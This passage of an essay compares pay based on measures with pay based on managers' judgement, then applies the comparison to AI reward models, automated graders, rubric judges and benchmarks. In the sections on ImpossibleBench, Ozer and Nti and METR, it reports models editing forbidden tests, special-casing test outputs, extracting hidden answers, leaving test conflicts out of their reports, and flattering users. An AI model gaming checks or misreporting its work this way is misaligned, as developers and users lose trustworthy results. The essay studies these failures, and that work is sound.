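At the bank, managers did better with a measure than without one, whereas in Pakistan managers' judgement did as well as the measure on test scores and seems to have been better for pupils in other ways. This may be because the bank's figures covered the profit from all its main products, while a test leaves out much of what schools try to achieve. But Manthei and Sliwka judged the bank's success by those same profits. If employees had sold customers loans they didn't need, as the Sears mechanics sold repairs, they would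 have counted the sales as gains, and any damage to the bank's reputation might have appeared only years later.

### How far the results carry

In both the Pakistani schools and the German bank, judgement worked worse when the manager knew less about the work. Better information may improve judgement more than a general instruction to be fair, but a manager who knows the facts can still have favourites. In *Hierarchy and Performance Pay* (2026), Genicot, Mansoor and Mansuri studied favouritism in a public service for farmers. Supervisors who allocated bonuses showed less favouritism and paid more attention to merit when someone oversaw them. Marginalised farmers gained better access to the service and higher yields.

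Taking the decision away from managers brings other problems. Kala and McKelway (2026), in *Power to the Personnel?*, compared awards that managers gave at their discretion with awards that workers decided by vote. Managers tended to pick people with good attendance and high productivity. Workers also favoured good attendance, but otherwise tended to pick colleagues who were sociable or likely to share the prize in return for votes. But workers talked to each other less about their work when managers chose the winners. Neither of these newer studies repeats the Pakistani comparison between managers' ratings and test results.

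None of the three earlier trials tested whether an employer would keep an unenforceable promise to pay. In Pakistan, the brackets fixed the total cost of raises. In Germany, a formula set the bonus pool, and in China, supervisors didn't pay for permanent posts out of their own budgets. Evaluators could be mistaken or biased, but they couldn't keep the money by giving a bad rating. The results therefore support using judgement when someone other than the evaluator has already committed the money. They provide little evidence about a small firm whose owner both judges the work and pays the bonus.

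The trials also followed people for about a year or less, which may be too short for them to learn how to game a new measure or win over a new evaluator. De Janvry and colleagues cite research by Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger, who found that Nigerian officials completed fewer public projects where incentives and monitoring were stronger, especially if the officials were more experienced. One possible reason is that officials learn over time how to influence their superiors.

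A pay scheme can also change who does the job over time. J-PAL's summary *The Effects of Performance Pay among Private School Teachers in Pakistan* reports that more effective teachers tended to move to schools with performance pay, though the effect after one year was small. Before the trial, the researchers had asked teachers which contract they preferred. The harsher discipline and extra test preparation under test-based raises occurred mainly among teachers who hadn't chosen performance pay. A school that let teachers choose might therefore see less of this behaviour than one that imposed test-based raises on everyone.

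## 2017 to 2026: training AI systems on human ratings and automatic checks

Like an employer, a company that trains an AI system has to choose whether to reward its agent on a measure or on someone's judgement. Here the developer is the principal and the model is the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the reward a developer writes to an incomplete contract. A developer can't write a reward that is right in every situation, just as an employer can't list everything a worker should and shouldn't do. For example, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it with the game's points. The system learned to spin in circles around targets that earned points and never finished the race.

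Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think developers should expect such gaps, as economists do, and design rewards with them in mind. They also apply the lesson of the multitask models. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly, but not for making room for other drivers, so a weaker reward for speed may work better.

They also describe how law and custom fill in terms missing from a human worker's contract, which may not happen for AI systems. Suppose a contract pays a woman for each box she carries across a room, and a vase appears in her way. She walks around it because she knows that breaking it would lose her money, hurt her reputation or trouble her conscience. A robot with the same reward has no such reason to avoid the vase, and knocks it over.

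### How ratings and checks become rewards

A developer first trains a language model on a large amount of text and on examples of good answers. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from human ratings or an automatic check.

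People can't rate every answer that a model produces in training, so developers collect a sample of ratings and generalise from it. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. After many such comparisons, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices. The reward model gives each answer a score R, usually on the assumption that

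chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 = 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. The developer then trains the original model to raise these scores, with no rater involved.

An automatic grader is a program that scores the model's output. In mathematics, it compares the final answer with the known one, and for code, it runs a set of tests. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This score is the closest thing in AI training to a verifiable measure, since anyone can run the program again and get the same result.

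Fitting a reward model to human ratings turns a judgement into a measure. A rater may recognise a new trick, but a reward model scores answers using only patterns in past ratings. If longer answers were always better in the rated sample, the model may learn to reward length itself. Training will then produce answers far longer than any the raters saw, and the scores will keep rising.

### What changes when the agent is a model

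The contract models' account of distortion applies directly to AI training, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, regardless of its value. Their account of effort substitution also applies, as long as some resource is scarce. Answer length and computing time are both limited, so flattering the user can take the place of checking the facts.

Reinforcement learning normally raises a model's average score, and a model, unlike a risk-averse worker, doesn't have to be compensated for uncertainty. Risk aversion, r in the earlier formula, is therefore zero, and noise is no reason to weaken the incentive. Noise still does harm, because a developer who picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers is partly selecting for luck in the scoring.

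A model can't refuse the job either. Sears had to pay for the effort that went into needless repairs, but a developer pays only for computing time, so gaming hurts the developer mainly through what it displaces or damages. Training also has no obvious equivalent of a pay rate. Multiplying every reward by ten may change nothing, because some common training methods adjust for the scale of the rewards. The nearest equivalent of incentive strength is how far training moves the model from where it started.

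In the 1994 model, an employer can use only limited judgement in setting rewards because workers may doubt that it will pay an unwritten bonus. This limit doesn't apply to AI training, because the training software applies the reward at once and the developer saves nothing by withholding it. A developer can therefore use as much judgement as it can afford, provided that the judgement is good.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out another difference, which is that human workers have their own aims, whereas an AI system's aims are in principle the ones its designer chose. They add that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because once the written reward differs from what the designer wanted, the system and the designer have different aims too.

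### True quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a developer pushes a reward model's scores too high. Human ratings were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. Then they optimised answers against the smaller models and tracked how the gold score changed.

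The gold score rose at first and then fell, although the smaller model's score kept climbing. One way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method they found

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The distance d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and d² is a standard quantity called the KL divergence. Here α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β. The table uses made-up values, α = 1 and β = 1/4, to show the shape of the curve.

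| Answers to choose from, n | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose this formula because it fitted the data they had seen, which went only up to n = 1,000. It then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit alone. For reinforcement learning, the formula d(α − β ln d) fitted, and it also rises and then falls.

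The fall must come from something closer to distortion than to ordinary noise. If the reward model's errors were normally distributed noise that varied as much as true quality, half of any gain in the score would be real, and average quality would keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where its scores stop following quality. Larger reward models were less prone to this problem, as were those trained on more comparisons. Penalising the model being trained for moving too far from its starting point had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

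Gao and colleagues also worked out what might happen if a developer stopped several times to collect fresh ratings and fit a new reward model. They calculated that using k rounds instead of one would raise the final gold score by βd ln k, but they did not test the simplifying assumptions behind this formula. Refitting the reward model in this way resembles a firm replacing a measure before its workers learn to game it.

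The experiment's weakness is that it used a gold model in place of human raters, so it doesn't show what happens when an answer fools people. Researchers had already seen raters fooled in 2017, when a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

Some newer methods train a model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality and found that quality rose and then fell with these methods too. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted this pattern well. The problem remains without a reward model because the old comparisons still act as a fixed measure.

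More ratings help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified setting that the gain in true quality can't exceed

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If every answer were relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the ceiling on M's side by only 37%. It also makes little sense to let the model move further from its starting point than the ratings can support.

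Aouad and colleagues used a much larger gold model than Gao and colleagues had, and their results closely followed the predicted square root of a logarithm. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. They selected or reweighted answers from an existing model instead of training a new one, and they have not yet tested the result with human raters.

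### Passing the tests without doing the task

Automatic graders avoid the errors that fatigue and flattery cause in human raters, but their tests cover only some of what a program should do. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 automatically graded computer tasks and found that leading models could pass 323 of them (16%) without doing the task. The researchers then had one AI system look for exploits, another repair the grader, and a third check that legitimate solutions still passed. Each repair changed what the grader rewarded and exposed the next exploit, much as each revision of the job-training measures had. Repeating the cycle cut the success rate of known exploits from 62% to zero on one set of tasks, but on another set, a strong model still gamed the grader in 17% of attempts, down from 39%.

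An exploitable test does harm only if a model exploits it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models do. The researchers altered tests in existing sets of programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might require a function to return 4 while the altered test checked for 5. Models were told to follow the instructions, so passing an altered test was direct proof of gaming, which the workplace studies rarely had.

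OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks in one set based on real software projects, but 2.9% in a comparable set of short programming problems. Some models edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected output. More capable models generally cheated more, but Anthropic's newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

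Small changes in working conditions had large effects on cheating. On one set of short problems, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, without significantly affecting how well models did the original tasks. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating but made models worse at the original tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests preserved their performance on those tasks and prevented test editing, but not other kinds of cheating. When models could stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of software tasks fell from 54% to 9%, while Claude Opus 4.1's rate hardly changed.

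Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a similar experiment on newer models in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*. They wrote 20 small tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. They told the models to follow the specification and not to edit the tests, but also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Each model made 120 attempts.

| Model | Attempts with cheating | Reports that clearly explained the conflict, among those attempts |
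|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |

Ozer and Nti then added one sentence saying that the specification takes priority over a test that contradicts it, and they permitted the models to leave such a test failing and report it. None of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts. Before this change, many of them had apparently treated passing the tests as what the user most wanted. The extra guidance supplied a term missing from their instructions, as custom does for the woman with the boxes, but a developer can add a missing term only after thinking of it.

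Confusion doesn't fully explain the cheating, because the model's reasoning identified the conflict in 97% of the attempts with cheating. In about a third of the attempts with cheating, the reasoning identified the conflict but the final report either omitted it or implied that the code followed the specification. Asking models about their intentions would have given little warning, since GPT-5.6 Sol had rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas.

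Threats had less predictable effects than they do in a contract model. In an unplanned analysis of the three models in the original sample that cheated, a threat of shutdown made no difference, while repeated criticism for failing raised their rate of cheating from 68% to 86%. A notice that a human would review every change reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 but not by the others. In the main analysis, neither pressure nor the notice had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests.

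These experiments measure the behaviour of finished models, so they can't show whether training on automatic graders caused it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) provides suggestive evidence that it did. R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions, used exploits in 13.9% of attempts, 13.3 percentage points more than a comparison model. The gap is too large to be explained by chance, but the two models may differ in many ways besides their training rewards.

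### Rubrics and AI judges

No program can run a test on an essay or on advice about a family quarrel. For such tasks, researchers have begun to write a rubric, or list of criteria, and have another language model decide whether each answer meets them. The reward is

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where s is 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets a criterion and 0 if not, and w is the criterion's weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats an automatic check as the special case with a single criterion. A rubric can include more of what matters than a single check, but it still leaves out whatever its writer forgot, and the judge may be wrong about the rest.

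*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the judge's score into true quality, bias and noise, and counts it as gaming when training increases the bias. The biases include favoring long answers and answers that contain claims about their own quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that He and colleagues saw models add wordy evaluations of their own work, which misled the judge. This is an influence activity, like the mechanic's Friday talk with his manager. He and colleagues proposed adding criteria against it, but this works only for tricks somebody has noticed.

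*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect unfamiliar tricks that a model uses to raise its scores. Every 20 training steps, the judge used in training and a stronger judge from a different family of models both score the model's answers to new questions. If the training judge's scores exceed the stronger judge's by a growing margin, the model is probably learning to game the training judge. A judge that is always generous by the same amount doesn't affect the result, because only changes in the gap matter. The method can't detect a trick that fools both judges equally.

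The same researchers try to prevent gaming by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each step. Ederer and colleagues' coin toss was similar, but it relied on the agent's dislike of risk. A model trained for the highest average reward has no reason to hedge against risk, and each criterion still counts on average. Any benefit must come from how the model learns, perhaps because tricks that suit one exact list of criteria are rewarded less consistently. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training begins.

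Developers can also combine automatic checks with judgement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study that used automatic checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. Using both worked better than using either alone. Rubrics can help even where an automatic check exists, by penalising a mathematical solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

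### Does the harm grow without limit?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue from the multitask model that no improvement in evaluation will get rid of gaming. In their version, an AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among many qualities of its work, with diminishing returns to each. Quality i is worth wᵢ to the developer. If the evaluation covers it, it also earns a reward of rᵢ. The system behaves as though the quality's weight were

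λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it

(1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't

where λ is the extent to which the evaluation, as opposed to the developer's real aims, drives behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that no uncovered quality gets more effort than it should, and that each gets less if returns are the same for every quality. The argument is sound. Uncovered qualities have the lowest weights relative to their value, and because effort is fixed, whatever the covered ones gain has to come from somewhere.

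They apply this to human ratings as well, arguing that a rating is finite and quality has more dimensions than any rating can capture. In particular, they treat a single overall score as covering a single quality. But in Baker's model, a single number causes no distortion if every action affects it in proportion to that action's value. A rater who reports one number may still have weighed accuracy, clarity and tact correctly. The theorem does apply to the things human raters miss, such as errors they don't know enough to spot, but it doesn't prove that every rating must leave something out.

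Wang and Huang also claim that the harm grows without bound as developers give AI systems more tools, such as web browsers and databases. Each pair of tools may create a new quality to check, such as whether the system correctly passed one tool's output to the other. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 100 tools form 4,950. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities it covers shrinks towards zero.

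The harm doesn't necessarily keep growing as the evaluation covers less. All uncovered qualities have the same ratio of weight to value, 1 − λ, so effort among them need not be distorted. If the evaluation covered nothing, every weight would shrink by the same factor and the system would divide its effort perfectly. Wang and Huang rely on distortion rising as coverage falls, but their theorem only compares the system's choices with the ideal ones.

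Suppose all qualities are equally valuable and each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. The table shows the value the system produces as a share of the maximum possible. In the middle two columns, each quality the evaluation covers earns a reward equal to its value. In the last column, the total reward equals the combined value of all the qualities, however few the evaluation covers.

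| Share of qualities covered | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.5, fixed total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 94.9% | 77.4% | 89.4% |
| 10% | 96.5% | 57.5% | 55.5% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 77.3% | 19.7% |

When the reward per quality is fixed, partial coverage does the most damage, and the loss shrinks again as coverage approaches zero. Wang and Huang's conclusion holds in the last column, where the developer concentrates the same total reward on fewer and fewer qualities. That assumption is realistic if passing one test decides the whole reward, but they would need to add it. They sensibly suggest giving the same model more tools and seeing whether it gets worse at things nobody evaluates.

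They also propose that developers divide each quality's weight by its value before releasing a system, and expect too much effort on any quality whose ratio exceeds 1. When total effort is fixed, however, its allocation depends on how the ratios compare with each other. In the square-root example, ratios of 5, 1.1 and 0.5 would give three equally valuable qualities 94%, 5% and 1% of the effort. The second quality would get far less than the one-third share it should, even though its ratio is above 1.

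One of their examples is sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. If raters can't always distinguish an uncomfortable truth from a pleasant mistake, the reward will give too much weight to pleasing them.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which some 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

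OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the weights on them affect the result. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, which gives the model the same incentive to agree with them that Prendergast's yes man has to agree with his boss. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so how much the new signal contributed is uncertain.

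Before the release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly call the problem sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy.

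OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good figures because of a few people's impressions. It released the update because users had responded well. After two days of monitoring, it concluded that something was wrong. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later called the release the wrong decision. It had already admitted in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

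OpenAI responded by giving more weight to judgement. It committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the user trials look good, and it promised to take hands-on testing more seriously. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to the release process.

The testers had noticed a problem that the figures missed, and listening to them would have prevented this mistake. This case doesn't show how much weight such impressions deserve in general, because OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. A company that held back every model that felt slightly off would also hold back some good ones.

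## 2023 to 2026: judging AI systems by benchmarks or by expert review

A developer is the principal while it trains an AI system, but once it offers the system for sale, it becomes the agent of its customers and investors. They can seldom judge a system before paying for it, so they look at published results, and good results improve the developer's sales and reputation. Many of these results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A developer can raise its score by building a better system or by doing things that help only on the benchmark. The alternative is to have experts review the system's output.

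In the contract models, an employer with a poor measure can protect itself by tying less pay to that measure. A benchmark's designer lacks this defence, because the designer can choose the tasks and how to count them, but how much a good score is worth depends on the market.

### Code that passes the tests

Programming allows a direct comparison of the two methods, because a computer can run tests on code and an experienced programmer can read it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 tasks from open-source projects. Each task describes a fault or a missing feature, and the AI system writes a patch, or proposed change to the code. The system succeeds if its patch passes hidden tests. In the real projects, maintainers read each patch and decide whether to merge it.

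In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the tests with the maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The patches covered 95 tasks, and all but 31 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch. METR concluded that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after it allowed for inconsistency in their decisions.

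To measure that inconsistency, METR also gave the maintainers 47 patches that people had written for the same tasks and that the projects had in fact merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI models' approval rates by 0.68:

adjusted approval = share of patches accepted / 0.68

If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted approval would be 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because the human patches all pass. On average, the models' approval was 34.9 percentage points below their test scores before the adjustment and 24.2 points below afterwards. Those two gaps imply roughly these averages:

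| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Human patches already merged | 100% | 68% |
| AI attempts | 58% | 23% |
| AI attempts, adjusted | 58% | 33% |

The adjustment assumes that maintainers refuse good AI patches as often as good human ones, and that they never accept a bad one. If they also accepted one in ten of the bad patches that passed the tests, the share of good AI patches would be about 29% instead of 33%. The 68% figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't include that uncertainty. A reasonable range is 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. Noise in the maintainers' judgement is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the size of the gap is less certain than METR's figures suggest.

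The maintainers' reasons for refusing patches suggest distortion in the tests. Some patches that passed the tests didn't solve the problem, and others broke code elsewhere in the project. Better tests might have caught both. Other patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards, which the tests don't cover. This gap can arise without gaming, as with essay-writing in Holmstrom and Milgrom's school, because a system can neglect what the tests leave out even if it never sees the tests.

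METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of passing review. They had one attempt each, whereas human programmers normally revise their patches after a maintainer comments, and better instructions might have solved many of the problems. The maintainers also reviewed the patches without the automated checks they usually rely on. The gap seemed to widen by about 10 points a year, but this trend was only weakly significant, and not significant when METR counted only the models that had been the best of their time. Models newer than the five in the study may do better.

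An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, shows that a reviewer's verdict can also omit useful information. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR staff then read 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge, including four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one got the core of the task wrong. The tasks were harder than those in the later study. The human versions changed over 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the later study.

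Although the merge rate was zero, METR estimated that a person could fix the four patches that had passed the tests in an average of 26 minutes each. The original programmers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task. The estimate is rough, and METR's staff knew that an AI system had written the code, but it suggests that the test score of 38% overstated the system's value and the merge rate understated it.

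### Two benchmarks and their audits

OpenAI used expert review to create SWE-bench Verified. In the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, some tasks had unclear descriptions and some tests rejected correct work. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 it published the 500 that passed. About 18 months later it stopped using those too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision.

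OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, although the 2024 review was meant to remove such tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a programmer who chose another name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. For example, one original patch fixed three faults and the tests checked all three, but the task described only one.

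Of the 138 tasks, 82 (59.4%) were flawed. Those 82 make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The 59.4% rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark because the 138 tasks weren't a random sample. If nobody could solve the flawed tasks without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%.

Some models had been trained on material from the tasks. The projects are public, and companies train their models on public code, so a model's training data may include the human patch for a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning referred to the project's release notes announcing that setting. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about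 the tasks. All three could reproduce details of descriptions or patches, sometimes word for word.

Flawed tests lower a model's score and leaked answers raise it, but the two errors don't cancel out, because a leak helps most on tasks where the tests require something a programmer couldn't have guessed. A weaker model that has memorized the answers can therefore outscore a stronger one that hasn't. OpenAI's examples prove that models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores.

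METR had also checked for unfair tests. Its maintainers reviewed the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This conflicts less with OpenAI's audit than it seems. OpenAI looked for tests that could reject correct work, but such tests can also be right to reject a bad patch. OpenAI also picked tasks that a strong model found hard. And because METR's sample was small, one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of nearly a fifth.

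OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a second audit, which found similar faults in this benchmark. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 broken. Engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

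The audit is also a subjective assessment, and its result depended on who made it. The engineers chose overly lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Neither group looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any faults in those tasks went uncounted.

A broken task isn't necessarily impossible. If the engineers were right, and every task they rejected for reasons other than lax tests had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 75%. The best score was five points higher, so models must have passed some of these tasks. They may have guessed the missing requirement from the surrounding code or remembered it. OpenAI did find leaks in SWE-bench Pro, but they were rarer and less complete.

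OpenAI also competes on the benchmarks it audits. According to METR, Anthropic's models had led SWE-bench Verified for most of its history, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to discredit the benchmark. But readers don't have to trust OpenAI to accept the evidence. The tasks are public, the first audit's examples are specific enough for anyone to check, and the most damaging ones include OpenAI's own model.

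### How to score a cheat

Even with a sound set of tests, someone has to decide what counts as passing. METR usually summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to find the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

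METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. On one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

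| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

By the first method, which METR normally uses, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from earlier in the year. By the last method, GPT-5.6 Sol could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

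Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, honestly solving three, honestly failing three and cheating on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so the scoring rule determines whether these tasks are longer than the time horizon, equal to it or shorter.

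How to score an attempt in which the model cheated depends on what the reader wants to know. A customer who needs the work done gets nothing from a faked result, so for them it counts as a failure. Someone who wants to know what the model could do without cheating learns little from an attempt in which it cheated. Someone concerned about a model breaking out of its restrictions might regard a successful cheat as a worrying sign of ability.

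METR, an experienced evaluator, considered none of the three figures from its own measure robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, whose model it was evaluating. From these it judged that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it understood the review to be a check for confidential material and didn't change its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on private information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

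METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since it could have learned to avoid detection. If a company advertised a falling rate of detected cheating, the fall could therefore reflect either more honest models or better concealment.

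### Opinions by the million

Expert reviewers are expensive and may disagree, so another approach is to collect many ordinary opinions. Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, lets anyone type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The organisers use a formula like the one for reward models to turn the votes into a score for each model that accounts for the strength of its opponents. Chatbot Arena became the best-known ranking of AI systems.

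*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found several ways for companies to gain an advantage in this voting system, even though it seems hard to game. The voters are strangers who don't know which company's model they are judging, and they ask new questions every day, so there is no fixed list of answers to leak. The paper combined records of about two million comparisons with an audit of 243 models from 42 providers.

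The organisers had let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released its Llama 4 models. If all 27 were equally good and each version's score contained a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of the 27 scores would be about 20 points too high on average. Averaging over thousands of voters makes this gain smaller but doesn't remove it.

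In practice, the versions probably weren't equally good. If their true quality varied as much as the error did, the winner would score about 28 points above the average version, and half of that lead would reflect better quality. Private testing can therefore help a company find a better product, which is a fair reason to allow it. The organisers could remove the half due to luck by rescoring the winner using only new votes.

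Companies can also learn from the questions and votes, and the Arena distributed these unevenly. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Singh and colleagues estimated how much such data help by training a model on different mixtures. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a set of Arena-like questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They see this as a sign that companies can tailor models to the Arena without improving them in general. They may be right, but this result alone can't prove it, because a model that gets better at answering Arena users' questions has improved at something people want. Testing the claim would also require measuring how the model does elsewhere.

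*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises a similar concern, that some models may have adapted too closely to the formats and subjects popular on the Arena. If voters share a taste for confident, well-formatted answers, collecting more votes won't remove that bias, just as adding supervisors won't remove a prejudice they all share.

Several of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the Arena. They disclose this, and say they began to investigate because one of their own models seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its rivals. They raised this with the organisers in November 2024, and the next month the organisers promised in a published policy to show models at a consistent rate. According to Singh and colleagues, large differences remained, and models from Google or OpenAI appeared at up to ten times the highest rate they observed for some smaller developers.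 They think the problems may have built up gradually as an academic project made concessions to large companies, and they don't accuse the organisers of planning them.

They recommend that the organisers permanently publish every score, including those from private tests, which would let readers see how many attempts a company made to get its best score. They also recommend limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. In the example with equally good versions, this would cut the gain from luck from 20 points to about 8.

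### Secret and renewed questions

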